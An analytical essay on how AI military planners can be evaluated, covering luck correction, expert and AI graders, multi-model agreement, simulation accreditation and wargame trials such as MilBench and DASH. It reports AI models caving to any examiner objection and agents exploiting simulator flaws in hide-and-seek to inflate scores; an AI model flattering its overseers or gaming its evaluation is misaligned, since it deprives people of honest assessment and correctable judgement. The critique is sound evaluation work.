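With a tenfold reduction, it would take about four campaigns instead of 37 to tell a strategist that wins 70% of the time from one that wins 50%. But the method requires known odds, which poker has because its rules and deck are fixed. Nobody knows the odds that a government will negotiate once its port closes, and wrong odds bias the score. If good cards actually came 80% of the time in the example above, the corrections would average −30 chips instead of zero, and the program would score 30 chips too low per hand however many hands it played.

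Graders could apply the method to a few parts of a campaign. Engineers test how often missiles hit, and meteorologists know how often storms close a strait in October, so graders could correct for unusual luck with either. They would still need to estimate how much closer to victory a state is when it controls a port on day ten. DeepStack could supply its own estimates because it had learned a game with fixed rules. For war, the estimates would have to come from a simulation or experts.

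Analysts also have to choose their value estimates before seeing the results. Kim and Sandholm chose estimates for the Pluribus hands afterwards, to suit the conclusion they wanted, and could show with overwhelming statistical confidence either that Pluribus had won or that it had lost. Even when they aimed only to remove as much variation as possible, all 14 players appeared to win more than two big blinds (the larger compulsory bet) per hand. The players cannot all have won, because one player's gain in poker is another's loss, and even a tenth of a big blind per hand is considered immense. A military staff that decides after a war how lucky each event was has at least as much freedom to reach the verdict it prefers.

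### Experts and AI systems as graders

The US Army War College already grades strategic thinking in an oral examination that its students take after their core courses. Between February and March 2026, three faculty panels gave this examination to ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.2 in a pilot called MilBench (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, 2026, *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?*). The examiners chose two or three questions from the official list of 12, asked them aloud and followed up with questions of their own. They graded integration of course concepts, strategic thinking and communication, with B as the pass mark in each.

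All four models passed overall. On the college's scale, which has a maximum of 4.333, Claude averaged 3.98 (an A), while ChatGPT and Grok each averaged 3.38 and Gemini 3.28 (all B+). Boyce and colleagues found Claude's lead statistically significant. But the scores came from only eight examiners, each of whom graded several categories in the same session, so the scores are not fully independent.

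The examiners also knew they were grading machines. They disagreed about what made work good: one gave Claude an A+ in every category for being comprehensive and organised, while another preferred students who state an opinion and defend it. A third gave grades averaging in the A range but predicted in a later survey that the models would do below average or fail. If experts disagree this much about answers to set questions, they will probably disagree at least as much about a whole campaign.

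The models' answers to follow-up questions were the most revealing. When a panel challenged Claude on a planning error, it replied at once, "Of course. You're right." All four models tended to give way instead of defending a position, as some human students do. This matters because officers usually test a plan by attacking it. If the planner concedes to good and bad objections alike, officers can't use its concessions to find the plan's weaknesses.

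Boyce and colleagues state that the examination tests mastery of strategic frameworks, not independent decisions with serious consequences. Nobody carried out the models' proposals, so nobody can check whether higher grades correspond to better campaigns. Researchers would have to establish that link before a good grade could substitute for a victory in a strategist's track record.

AI judges are cheaper than professors and could grade thousands of plans. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, tested how consistent they are. An AI judge set the difficulty of each of 378 player actions from nine runs of a scripted crisis exercise, and a roll of a 20-sided die decided whether the action succeeded. Epstein then had the same AI judge the same actions again with the same die rolls. When the judge chose the difficulty freely, Opus 5 changed 15.9% of the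 outcomes and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed 13.5%. When the judge only adjusted a number from a rulebook, the figures fell to 2.9% and 6.1%.

A panel of four models from different developers reversed 40 of the 378 outcomes that the rulebook alone produced, but most of the reversals cancelled out, and the total number of successes rose by only eight. AI judges might therefore agree on how many of a strategist's plans are good while disagreeing about which ones. This matters to a commander, who has to decide on one plan at a time. A rulebook would make judges more consistent, but people would first have to agree on rules for grading campaigns. Epstein measured only how much rulings vary, which doesn't show whether a consistent judge is right.

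### Strange but sound plans

In 2016 DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, played the champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in their second game broke with conventional wisdom, and Go masters at first dismissed it as a mistake, but it proved pivotal. In *Alien Oracles* (2025), Hill, who teaches at the Army War College, and Blair, an Army officer, expect advanced AI to produce military plans of this kind. They compare move 37 with Ulysses Grant's Vicksburg campaign of 1863, when Grant left his supply lines and marched deep into enemy territory. His subordinate William Sherman expected disaster, but Grant took the city.

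Experts might well mark down a good plan because it is strange. The War College's rubric rewards both creative thinking and command of the curriculum. We can't tell from MilBench which counts for more, because it included no strange plan already known to be good. The critics of Mantua had all the facts but never considered an option that had gone out of fashion.

But Hill and Blair's examples are strange plans that worked, and people remember those. Clausewitz thought that in 1797 Bonaparte relied on the terror his name inspired, and that he did so again in 1812, when he marched on Moscow and it failed him. Most strange plans are probably bad. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 in 100 are sound, and that experts reject 90% of the unsound ones and 80% of the sound ones. They would approve 11 plans, two of them sound. Their approval would raise the chance that a strange plan is sound only from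 10% to 18%, and their rejection would lower it only to 9%.

Go players could find out that AlphaGo's move 37 was good because the game continued under fixed rules and they could study the position as often as they liked. If a general staff rejects a strange plan, it never finds out what the plan would have achieved.

### When several AI systems agree

Hill and Blair argue that the more creative an AI's plan is, the harder it will be to understand, so commanders should not make their trust depend on explanations. They propose giving the same problem to several independently built AI systems. If the systems agree, the commander receives the plan with a reason to trust it. If they disagree, humans investigate why. The proposal follows the practice of field artillery crews, who fire only when independently calculated firing data match within a tolerance, and correct their aim by watching where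 the shells land.

The comparison with artillery is weaker than it seems. Artillery calculations rest on well-tested ballistics, so the second calculation mainly has to catch slips, and two crews seldom make the same one. But planning systems may share a mistaken belief about the enemy, and nobody can see a campaign's results until after it has begun.

The value of agreement depends on how often the systems make the same error. Suppose each of three systems proposes an unsound plan 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three plans are unsound in 0.8% of cases and all three are sound in 51.2%. Even if the three unsound plans were always identical, a plan that all three systems agreed on would be unsound only 1.5% of the time.

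Now suppose that on 10% of problems all the systems share a misconception and fail together, while on the rest each fails independently one time in nine. Each system still fails 20% of the time, but a plan all three agree on is now unsound 14% of the time. Requiring more systems to agree makes this worse, because independent errors prevent agreement on many sound plans while the shared misconception still produces agreement on unsound ones. With ten systems, a unanimous plan is unsound 27% of the time, more often than a plan from one system alone. Accepting a majority would avoid this, but the failure rate could not fall much below 10% however many systems voted.

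Researchers can count shared errors on examination questions with known answers. Campaign plans have no known answers, so the evidence of shared errors in them is indirect. In MilBench, all four models chose the Indo-Pacific when the examiners let them pick a regional command to discuss. Boyce and colleagues suspect that this reflected the amount of public material about that region rather than four independent judgements. Models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, so they may still make the same errors.

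Epstein's results also cast doubt on using disagreement as a warning sign. His panel recorded how far apart its four members' ratings were, and the spread did not predict which rulings were fragile. Many disagreements may also be noise. When judges chose the difficulty freely, replacing Opus 5 with Gemini 3.1 Pro changed 17.5% of outcomes, but swapping two judges with no real difference between them would have changed about 14.7%. A staff using Hill and Blair's method should therefore run each system several times on the same problem to learn how often its own answers differ, before investigating why they differ from another system's. Epstein's judges ruled on single actions in an exercise, and planners may behave differently.

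The proposal would also filter out many of the plans it was meant to save. If only one system finds a plan as unexpected as move 37, the plan goes to humans, who are likely to find it as strange as Sherman found Grant's and reject it. It would get through only if several systems found it independently. Their agreement would be better evidence than a single system's confidence, but only to the extent that they had learned from different material.

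Disagreement could still be useful, because systems that propose different plans would give officers real alternatives to compare. Clausewitz expects a critic to think of the means that the commander did not use, but in the case of Mantua none of the critics thought of them. Officers could also ask each system for forecasts, such as when the garrison will run short of fuel, and check some of them before the campaign ends.

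## Can the simulations that test AI planners be trusted?

A staff that can't audit a plan can still test it in a simulation. It could run the blockade of the port ten thousand times in a night, varying the weather and the enemy's moves, and count the wins. The AI strategist would then have completed more simulated campaigns than there have been wars between states since 1816. But how useful those wins are as evidence about a real war depends on how closely the simulation matches one.

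### How the Pentagon accredits a simulation

Armed forces have a procedure for checking that match. *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024), a Department of Defense instruction that binds all the US armed services, divides it into three parts. In verification, programmers check that the simulation does what its designers specified. If the design has a frigate burning 40 tonnes of fuel a day on patrol, the simulated frigate must burn 40 tonnes, whether or not real ones do. In validation, experts determine how accurately the simulation represents the real world for its intended use. In accreditation, officials certify that the simulation is acceptable for a specific purpose.

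Each military service has the final say on how a simulation models its own forces, and the Defense Intelligence Agency has the final say on foreign forces. For the blockade, the Agency would rule on the range of the enemy's simulated missiles. But the instruction doesn't assign anyone to rule on how to model the enemy government's decision whether to negotiate, and the whole campaign depends on that decision.

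Accreditation holds only for a stated use because a simulation can be accurate enough for one decision and misleading for another. A model that treats every crew as fully rested may still help a navy decide how many tankers to buy, but it would be a poor guide to whether the fleet can keep up a blockade for a third month. The statement of use must therefore cover the class of problem, how the staff will apply the simulation and what kind of output it will produce. Staffs must also record which version of the software and data they checked. The military standard MIL-STD-3022 provides templates for these records so that later users can see what earlier ones did.

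The rules are stricter when a simulation replaces live tests of a weapon. The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) sets out roughly this sequence:

1. The agency responsible for realistic testing decides what the simulation must achieve, including how much uncertainty is acceptable.
2. The simulation's managers predict the results of live tests, and testers then carry out those tests under matching conditions.
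3. The managers correct the simulation and repeat the cycle. They may not validate it with data they used to build or fit it.
4. The agency accredits the simulation. Only then can the runs that count begin, unless the Pentagon's test director grants a waiver.

Where live data are missing, managers may validate the simulation piece by piece, extrapolate using physical laws or ask experts to review it. The lack of live data may also prevent accreditation.

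A companion manual, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), is the Department of Defense's main guide to testing weapons and other systems that contain AI. Testers must keep a set of test data that the developers never see, and any simulation they use must pass the checks above. But the manual doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) or generative AI, which includes planners built on language models, such as COA-GPT. The Department plans to update the manual once test procedures for these kinds of AI mature.

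### The F-35's simulated air defences

The Joint Simulation Environment shows how much work validation takes even for one type of aircraft. It is a set of networked cockpit simulators in which pilots fly the F-35 fighter against modern air defences. According to the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the Pentagon needed it because test ranges can't offer the newest threats or enough threats at once. Pilots had to fly 64 trials in the simulator before the F-35 could finish its operational testing, and the Pentagon could not approve full-rate production until that testing was over.

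The F-35 simulator was years late, and the services kept fielding the aircraft in the meantime. In *F-35 Program Stalled in 2022*, published early in 2023, the watchdog group POGO doubted that officials would ever finish the simulator, which had been in development for seven years. The official target for completing the trials was the end of August. DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, the test office's report for fiscal 2022, rated that date at risk because validation might uncover more faults. Navy Times' *DOD delays key F-35 tests, lowering chance of 2023 production decision* (2023) reported that a production decision in fiscal 2023 was becoming unlikely even if the target held.

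The F-35's simulation trials finally ended on 21 September 2023, according to ExecutiveBiz's *F-35 Program Completes Joint Simulation Environment Tests*. They were the last 42% of the mission trials the test programme required. The Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024.

DOT&E reported that the simulator still had 65 unresolved deficiencies when the programme certified it as ready for the trials, on the recommendation of the agencies that accredited it. Accreditation meant that testers judged the simulator good enough for these trials. DOT&E added that it must be kept up to date as the F-35 and other weapons change. The simulator is also expanding to cover other weapons systems, according to the commander of AFOTEC, the Air Force's test centre, and each new use will need its own accreditation.

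Despite its delays, this simulator was much easier to check against reality than any model of a campaign. Testers can fly a real F-35 towards a real radar, record the distance at which the radar detects it, and check whether the simulator gives the same distance. They can repeat the flight at another height or in other weather, and physical laws give them some basis for extrapolating from one radar to ten. Testers of a campaign model cannot repeatedly blockade a real port to see whether the simulated government gives in when the real one does. The only full-scale data on campaigns come from past wars, which are few, and modellers have often already used those data to build their models.

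### Combat models against real battles

Many models of large battles descend from equations that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War. Let x and y be the numbers of soldiers on each side. If every soldier can aim at any enemy, each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting at it:

dx/dt = −a·y and dy/dt = −b·x

Here a and b measure how effective each side's fire is. This is called the square law because an army's strength grows with the square of its numbers. If 1,000 soldiers fight 800 equally good ones until the smaller force is destroyed, √(1,000² − 800²) = 600 of the 1,000 survive. If both sides instead fire blindly into the area the enemy occupies, a side's losses also depend on its own numbers. Under this linear law the two sides lose equal numbers, and only 200 of the 1,000 survive.

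Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, compared Lanchester laws with daily records of two of the largest battles of the Second World War. None of the basic laws fitted the records particularly well, and none was consistently better than the others. With suitable coefficients, they all gave about the same result.

But laws that match the past equally well can recommend different plans. Suppose the 1,000 soldiers could catch the 800 in two halves and fight 400 at a time. Under the square law, about 825 of them would survive instead of 600, so a planner should be willing to sacrifice a lot to divide the enemy. Under the linear law, 200 would survive either way, so that sacrifice would be wasted. The records of Kursk and the Ardennes don't show which law the planner should use.

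*Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) describes the Quantified Judgment Model of the American colonel Trevor Dupuy, in which a force's combat power depends on factors such as morale, training, surprise and leadership as well as numbers. Dupuy estimated the relative quality of two armies by comparing the results of their battles with what the rest of his formula predicted. This can describe a past war well, but a staff needs the estimate before the war starts, when there are no battles to calculate it from. Under the Pentagon's test rules, the staff also could not validate the model with the same battles used to calculate the estimate.

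Gallitelli, an Italian Army major, doesn't reject such models. He cites Christopher Lawrence, who used a database of 752 battles fought between 1904 and 1991 to argue that force ratios and casualty estimates are useful. But Gallitelli concludes that human factors are too hard to measure for the models to predict reliably. He also quotes a warning, from a 1988 congressional publication about analyst Joshua Epstein's model of a war in Europe, that no quantitative method of this kind could predict the outcome of a real conflict.

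The Gulf War of 1991 provided a public test. Forecasts before the ground war commonly put American casualties in the thousands, and some in the tens of thousands. About 150 Americans died in battle and fewer than 500 were wounded. The forecasters were right about who would win but greatly overestimated the casualties. Such an overestimate could lead a government to abandon a war it would have won with few losses, and an underestimate could lead it into a disaster.

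Davis and Blumenthal (1991), in the RAND paper *The Base of Sand Problem*, argued that the Pentagon was relying more and more on elaborate models while doing too little research on how combat works. Later evidence suggests that the problem has persisted. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, cite a 2022 review which found that, apart from physics-based models, few tactical or operational models had ever been adequately validated. Commanders still receive inadequately validated models as aids to thinking. That may be reasonable when experienced officers know a model's weaknesses and discount its results, but rewarding an AI planner for winning in the model does not teach it to discount them.

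### Why a planner finds the errors

A staff that tests four plans will benefit from an error in the simulation only by accident. An AI planner that searches thousands of plans for the highest score will tend to find ones that exploit such errors, because exploiting an error raises a plan's score.

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, a 2019 OpenAI paper by Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, describes AI players that learned to exploit flaws in a simulated game of hide-and-seek. Two teams learned by trial and error in a world with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders learned to build shelters, the seekers learned to climb in over ramps, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps in place. After hundreds of millions of games, the seekers learned to climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box across the floor to the shelter. This worked because the simulator let a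 player move a box it was holding even while standing on top of it. In other runs, hiders used flaws in the simulated physics to push the ramps out of the playing area.

The researchers could spot these tricks because everyone knows that people can't ride a box by pulling on it. A similar trick in a campaign plan might look like sound planning. The planner may keep ships at sea for ninety days if the simulated crews never tire, or bomb a railway once and send the aircraft elsewhere if the simulated enemy never repairs it. A reviewer would have to know what the simulation left out to see why the plan scored so well.

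Even without such obvious flaws, a simulator overrates the plan that scores highest. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Suppose that candidate plans have a 50% chance of success on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and that the simulator's errors have the same standard deviation and are unrelated to how good each plan is. A staff that picks the best of ten plans will see a score of about 72%, while the plan's true chance of success is about 61%. A planner that picks the best of 1,000 will see about 96%, while the true figure is 73%. The larger search finds a better plan, but it also doubles the overstatement, from 11 points to 23.

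The overstatement is probably even larger for the most original plans. Modellers mostly check their simulations against operations that armed forces have carried out or practised. A plan as unusual as Grant's march to Vicksburg would depend on parts of the simulation that nobody has checked.

### The floor under the risk of failure

Running a simulation more times reduces only statistical uncertainty, which comes from chance. The Department of Defense distinguishes this from systematic uncertainty, which comes from a constant error and stays the same however many samples testers collect.

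Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance that the simulator is wrong about something the plan depends on, and that the plan fails half the time if so. Call the chance of failure when the simulator is right f. The total risk is then

0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × f = 10% + 0.8f.

Simulated wins can lower only the bound on f. After 59 straight wins, the zero-failure bound on f is 5%, which puts the total risk of the plan failing in the real campaign at up to 14%. After 100,000 straight wins, the bound on f is about 0.003%, but the total risk is still 10%.

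The true risk may well be higher, because the plan may have won because of an error in the simulator. Suppose an accurate simulator would pass half of all candidate plans, but one with a critical error in the planner's favour would pass all of them. If the chance of such an error is 20% before the test, it rises to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one in three, once a plan passes, and the minimum risk rises to about 17%.

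Evidence from outside the simulator can lower the floor. Suppose the navy tests the doubtful part of the plan at sea, in a trial that would reveal the error, if it exists, 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the trial goes well, the chance of an error falls from 20% to 0.04/0.84, or 4.8%, and the floor falls from 10% to 2.4%. No number of extra simulated wins could lower it that far. But the assumptions that most need checking are often about what the enemy will do, and the navy can't arrange a trial of those.

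### Practice in 2026

Armed forces are nevertheless making simulation faster and giving AI a larger part in it. The US Air Force first used its WarMatrix system operationally in a two-week wargame that ended on 27 March 2026. *Air Force Completes GE 26 Wargame, Debuts WarMatrix Platform* (Jamison, 2026) reports that more than 150 people took part and that physics-based simulation helped determine what happened in each 24-hour move. WarMatrix uses AI to speed up the analysis and records the decisions and evidence behind each result. Reviewers can use this record to trace why the simulation produced a result, but they would still need outside data to know whether the result was realistic.

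The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory announced a similar project, the GenWar Lab, for 2026. It was to combine language models with physics-based simulations so that officers could set up and change scenarios in ordinary language. A staff could then run many more scenarios, but the systematic errors would remain.

Some researchers already treat a simulated win as verification of a plan. In *IFPV*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had language models plan attacks by bombers and fighters on a defended command centre, then tested the plans against an opponent trained to predict the attackers' movements. They call this "high-fidelity" verification, but the battlefield is a flat map, each fight lasts at most 20 simulated seconds, and the opponent learned from data produced by the same simulator. *IFPV* reports no comparison with real combat.

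The results also show that a score depends heavily on the assumed enemy, so a developer could truthfully report very different success rates for the same planner. In the easier of two scenarios, plans by Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 48% of the time against the trained opponent, 59% against a more basic one, and 100% when the language model GLM-5 ran the defence.

Eliahu Niewood, who directs studies and analysis for the Department of the Air Force, acknowledged a more basic gap on 30 November 2026. He said the fog of war "is not something we really know how to incorporate", even for American forces. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports that Niewood hopes AI might help by imitating individual commanders and operators. That could make simulated commanders hesitate or misread reports, as real ones do. But modellers would still need data on real commanders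 to check the imitations, and another speaker noted that China hasn't recently fought a major regional war for Americans to observe.

Niewood also plans to use the same AI tools for both sides. If one model writes the plan and plays the enemy, the plan may succeed only because the simulated enemy makes the choices the planner would make. Niewood himself pointed out that adversaries may think differently. Huang and colleagues avoided the problem in one case by not letting GLM-5 run the defence against its own plans.

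### Comparing plans instead of predicting results

Defenders of combat models answer much of this criticism well by pointing out that a military staff needs to know whether a blockade is better than a landing, and rarely whether the blockade would succeed 60% or 90% of the time. If the simulator's errors raise both plans' scores equally, the difference between the scores is still right.

A simulator compares two plans more reliably when the plans are similar. Suppose its error for each plan has a standard deviation of 10 points, and the errors for the two plans have a correlation of r. The error in the difference then has a standard deviation of 10 × √(2(1 − r)). Two blockades that differ only in their starting dates rely on nearly all the same assumptions, so r might be 0.9, which gives a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. A blockade and a landing may share few assumptions. If r is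 zero, the standard deviation is about 14 points, larger than for either plan alone. Comparisons are therefore more reliable for adjusting a plan than for judging an AI's proposal that is quite unlike what the staff would have done.

The results in *IFPV* partly support the reply. In the harder scenario, DeepSeek-V3's plans did better than Gemini's, and Gemini's did better than Qwen3-Max-Thinking's, against all three opponents, although the success rates varied widely. But the ranking of individual plans was much less stable. Huang and colleagues tested seven plans against a basic opponent and two trained ones. One plan had the highest success rate against the basic opponent (84%) and the lowest against one of the trained opponents (50%). Another went from lowest (62%) to highest (90%). Luck may explain part of this, because the samples may have been small. Some reported percentages, such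 as 53.3%, can't come from the 100 runs listed in the settings.

A third plan succeeded between 73% and 80% of the time against every opponent. A staff could look for plans like this one, which do well under many sets of assumptions, instead of the plan that scores highest under one. The search would protect the staff only against enemies that someone had thought to simulate, but it would keep the choice from depending on a single guess about the enemy.

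A ministry could also compare an AI strategist with a human staff by giving both the same simulated campaign. If the AI had trained in that simulator, it might win by exploiting errors in the simulator that the officers had no chance to learn. The ministry would need a simulator that the AI had never used, much as the Pentagon requires test data that developers have never seen.

Simulations are also better for rejecting plans than for approving them. If the blockading ships would run out of fuel on day nine, the plan fails whatever the enemy's government decides. The staff can check the fuel figures against real ships.

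## What do results in wargames show so far?

A simulated enemy can do only what its programmers or its training allow, whereas in a wargame people play the enemy. In a wargame of the blockade, officers playing the neighbour's government would decide whether to negotiate once the port closed, and they might try something no modeller had considered, such as supplying the garrison from fishing boats. Most of the AI planning tools that armed forces have publicly tested were tested in wargames or similar staff exercises.

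### Who controls what in a wargame

Several groups produce a wargame's result, as Peter Perla explains in *The Art of Wargaming* (1990), a standard American book on the subject. A sponsor decides what the game is for. Designers write the scenario, which fixes the forces, their starting positions and what each side wants. The players choose their moves, and umpires decide what those moves achieve, using rules, dice, a computer model or their own judgement.

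The US Naval War College recently hosted its largest game, Global 21, with more than 700 participants and nine 20-hour days of play. *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*, by Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk, explains that in the college's traditional games, players write orders, adjudicators carry them out as "competent subordinate commanders," and experts determine the results of combat. If an AI strategist gave a vague order to close a strait, a good adjudicator would turn it into a sensible patrol plan, and the AI would get the credit.

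Perla therefore values wargames for exploring how people make decisions, not for calculating who would win. One game can show planners a possibility they have to deal with, such as the enemy feeding the garrison from fishing boats, but not how likely it is, because other players might not have thought of it. Playing the game repeatedly would help, but getting the 37 results needed to tell a strategist who wins 70% of games from one who wins 50% would take 333 days if each game lasted as long as Global 21.

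### Millennium Challenge 2002

In the summer of 2002, US Joint Forces Command ran Millennium Challenge, an experiment costing about $250 million that combined computer simulation with troop exercises. The command wanted to test new ideas for defeating a regional power quickly. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded Red, the enemy side.

Blue, the American side, expected to listen in on Red's electronic communications, so Van Riper sent orders by motorcycle courier. When Blue's fleet came within range, he struck first with cruise missiles and a swarm of small boats. In the simulation, the attack sank an aircraft carrier and more than a dozen other ships. The controllers then refloated the fleet and continued the game.

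Van Riper said the rest of the exercise was not a real test. He said the controllers made Red expose its air defences so that Blue could destroy them, forbade Red to fire on aircraft bringing in Blue's troops, and gave his staff instructions that overrode his own. He gave up command of Red partway through and complained afterwards that the organisers had scripted a Blue victory.

Senior officers at the command denied that anyone had rigged the experiment. They argued that it had many purposes besides finding out who would win, and that thousands of live troops would have had nothing to do if the war had ended when the fleet sank. But in its final report, the command conceded much of Van Riper's case, acknowledging that the controllers had restricted Red's free play so much that the end state was scripted, which ensured that Blue would win.

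Refloating the fleet was a reasonable way to use the troops' time, but if controllers would arrange a victory for any plan, the victory is no evidence of the plan's quality. The sinking was more informative because Red was still playing freely, although the result also depended on how the computer modelled missiles and ships' defences. Anyone judging an AI strategist by its wargames would therefore need to know who could restart a game, what the enemy players were forbidden to do, and whether the record includes games that the controllers stopped. The organisation that pays for the games may also want the AI to succeed.

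### The Air Force's DASH trials

The US Air Force has published figures from a series of trials in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. After the first trial, in April 2025, the colonel in charge told Breaking Defense that the software's errors were "on par with human error".

In DASH 2 in July 2025, six companies and one Air Force team built tools to choose the best available weapon for an already identified target. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force as saying that the software took about eight seconds to produce ten courses of action, while human operators took 16 minutes to produce three. That is about 0.8 seconds per course of action for the software and 320 seconds for the humans, which probably explains the claim in Breaking Defense's *Air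 Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that the software was about 400 times faster.

The accounts of quality are less clear. The official release, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, says the software was as accurate as humans. It adds that one tool's recommendations were 70% valid and that a single adjustment would have raised this above 90%. Major General Claude said that not all the plans were viable. He illustrated the kind of error with software choosing an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud.

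Errors like that matter more when the software produces so many plans. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, roughly 300 per problem. If 70% were valid, about 90 of those 300 would be invalid. An officer who spent 30 seconds on each plan (an illustrative figure) would need two and a half hours to check all 300, longer than the 16 minutes that operators took to write their own. The officer could check only the software's first choice, but the result would then depend on how well the software ranks its plans, and the release gives no figure for that.

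DASH 3, held in September 2025, used harder problems, such as moving aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a disabled ship. Military personnel from the United States, Canada and Britain took part. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that the AI systems produced courses of action in under a minute, while people typically took about 19 minutes. The best tool produced plans that were "viable and tactically valid" 97% of the time, compared with 48% for people.

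Much of this large gap may come from the design of the trial. Colonel John Ohlund, who was leading the trials by then, described the conditions in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately put the operators under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training. Most had worked only on air operations, and one had just two years' training. Both the people and the software received about 20 pages of briefing documents, but the people had to remember them. The company with the 97% score had reformatted all the data and adjusted the spreadsheets so that its software could use them.

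The 97% is also the score of the best of several tools, and the Air Force hasn't published the other scores, so readers face the same problem as a buyer who sees only the best of a hundred candidate strategists. Henley doesn't say how many plans the evaluators scored, who they were, whether they knew which plans came from software, or what made a plan viable. If 32 of 33 plans were viable, for example, the true error rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence.

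Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of battle management. If software performed each step correctly 97% of the time and errors were independent, it would complete all 13 without an error only 67% of the time (0.97^13).

The most important limit is that a viable plan can still lose, and in many battles both sides have one. The tools accounted for fuel, timing, routes and risk, which can determine whether aircraft are able to carry out a plan. Whether the plan works also depends on how the enemy responds, which the published scores don't measure.

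Reports from 2026 describe similar measurements. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports faster decisions and better teamwork between people and machines in a related experiment. Executive Gov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* reports findings on operators' workload and how well Air Force and Space Force personnel worked together.

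### Officers and AI in staff-college games

Staff colleges set larger problems than DASH did, but they have published mostly anecdotes. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a game about operations in the Pacific, held at the US Army War College on 18 July 2025. One team had access to Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. The organisers at first discouraged the team from using it. As soon as they allowed it, the players asked Donovan for a solution.

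Donovan's plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The players took half an hour to notice, and even then one of them defended the plan by saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay, which Wilcox and Metcalf attribute to anchoring, people's tendency to stay too close to the first answer they see.

In the War College's oral examination, by contrast, the AI models abandoned their answers when examiners challenged them. If officers and the software defer to each other, the first plan that either proposes may go ahead without proper testing.

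In a second exercise, student strategists planned a response to a Chinese cyberattack. They left Taiwan out of their proposals, and Donovan didn't prompt them to consider it. Wilcox and Metcalf draw a broader conclusion from this, arguing that generative AI can't reason about situations without precedent. But the scenario never mentioned Taiwan, and the students missed it too. One omission by a model released in 2024 can't establish that all such systems share this limit, and Wilcox and Metcalf themselves call their evidence anecdotal.

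*Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) describes a longer trial by the Marine Corps, covering five planning exercises at its Command and Staff College in 2024–25. A small number of students could use a language model in four of the exercises. The college measured how often they used it and surveyed them about its answers.

Students used the AI most during mission analysis, early in the planning process. Those who kept using it after that stage rated its answers more highly, but they may have continued because they were already getting good answers. Students were also more willing to use it outside their own specialities. For example, an artillery officer playing a logistics planner was much keener to consult it than he would have been about artillery. Students working within their specialities often found its answers redundant.

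This makes sense for people who want to learn, but officers therefore relied most on the software where they were least able to spot its mistakes. Chapa and Cantu say that the college never judged success by whether students produced flawless plans. The college's results can therefore guide training, but they don't show whether the software improved the plans.

A fairer test would randomly give the AI to half the teams, set every team the same problem against enemies who could play freely, and have judges grade the plans without knowing which teams had used the AI. The result would still apply only to teams of officers with an AI, so a ministry considering an AI strategist would also have to test plans that officers had not corrected.

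### A tournament between humans and AI

Marine Corps University plans a more direct contest, in which selected Marines and members of other services will play against an AI (Harper 2026, *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament*). There are no results yet, because the tournament will run from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027, according to MeriTalk's *Marine Corps’ New ‘Fight Club’ Pits Humans Against AI*. Players will fight battles between carrier strike groups and battles involving drone swarms in the commercial wargame Command Professional Edition. The company Strategy Robot built the AI opponent, which uses game theory to choose and adapt its moves.

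The tournament could produce hundreds of results against people trying to win, which no other trial described here has done. Because the software sets the odds of each missile hit, analysts could correct for luck much as poker researchers do.

But the scoring system is designed to rank the human players and would be misleading as a measure of the AI. Everyone must play at least five games in each scenario, and only their five best scores in each will count. If a player's scores average 50, with a standard deviation of 10, the expected average of his best five is 50 after five games and about 62 after 20, even if he hasn't improved. To measure the AI, the university would have to publish every game. A good result would still show skill in only two kinds of battle, under one program's rules, and a campaign planner also has to decide whether to fight those battles.

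### Too few military benchmarks

A benchmark is a standard set of problems with a fixed scoring method, which lets researchers compare AI systems without organising a wargame for each. *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, counts the studies that benchmark language models. The number rose from 54 in 2022 to 8,208 in 2025, but only about 2% of the studies concerned defence, and most of those tested knowledge relevant to cyberattacks or biological weapons. CSIS used a simple search of a public archive, so its count leaves out classified work.

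CSIS proposes a shared set of military benchmarks and "uplift studies", which compare how well people do the same task with and without AI. It also wants the Pentagon to test whether AI systems can interpret a commander's intent and handle ambiguity, as it would test junior staff officers. This would be much better than vendors' demonstrations. But several of its suggested measures, such as time saved and fewer errors, resemble those in DASH and could improve without changing a side's chances of winning the war.

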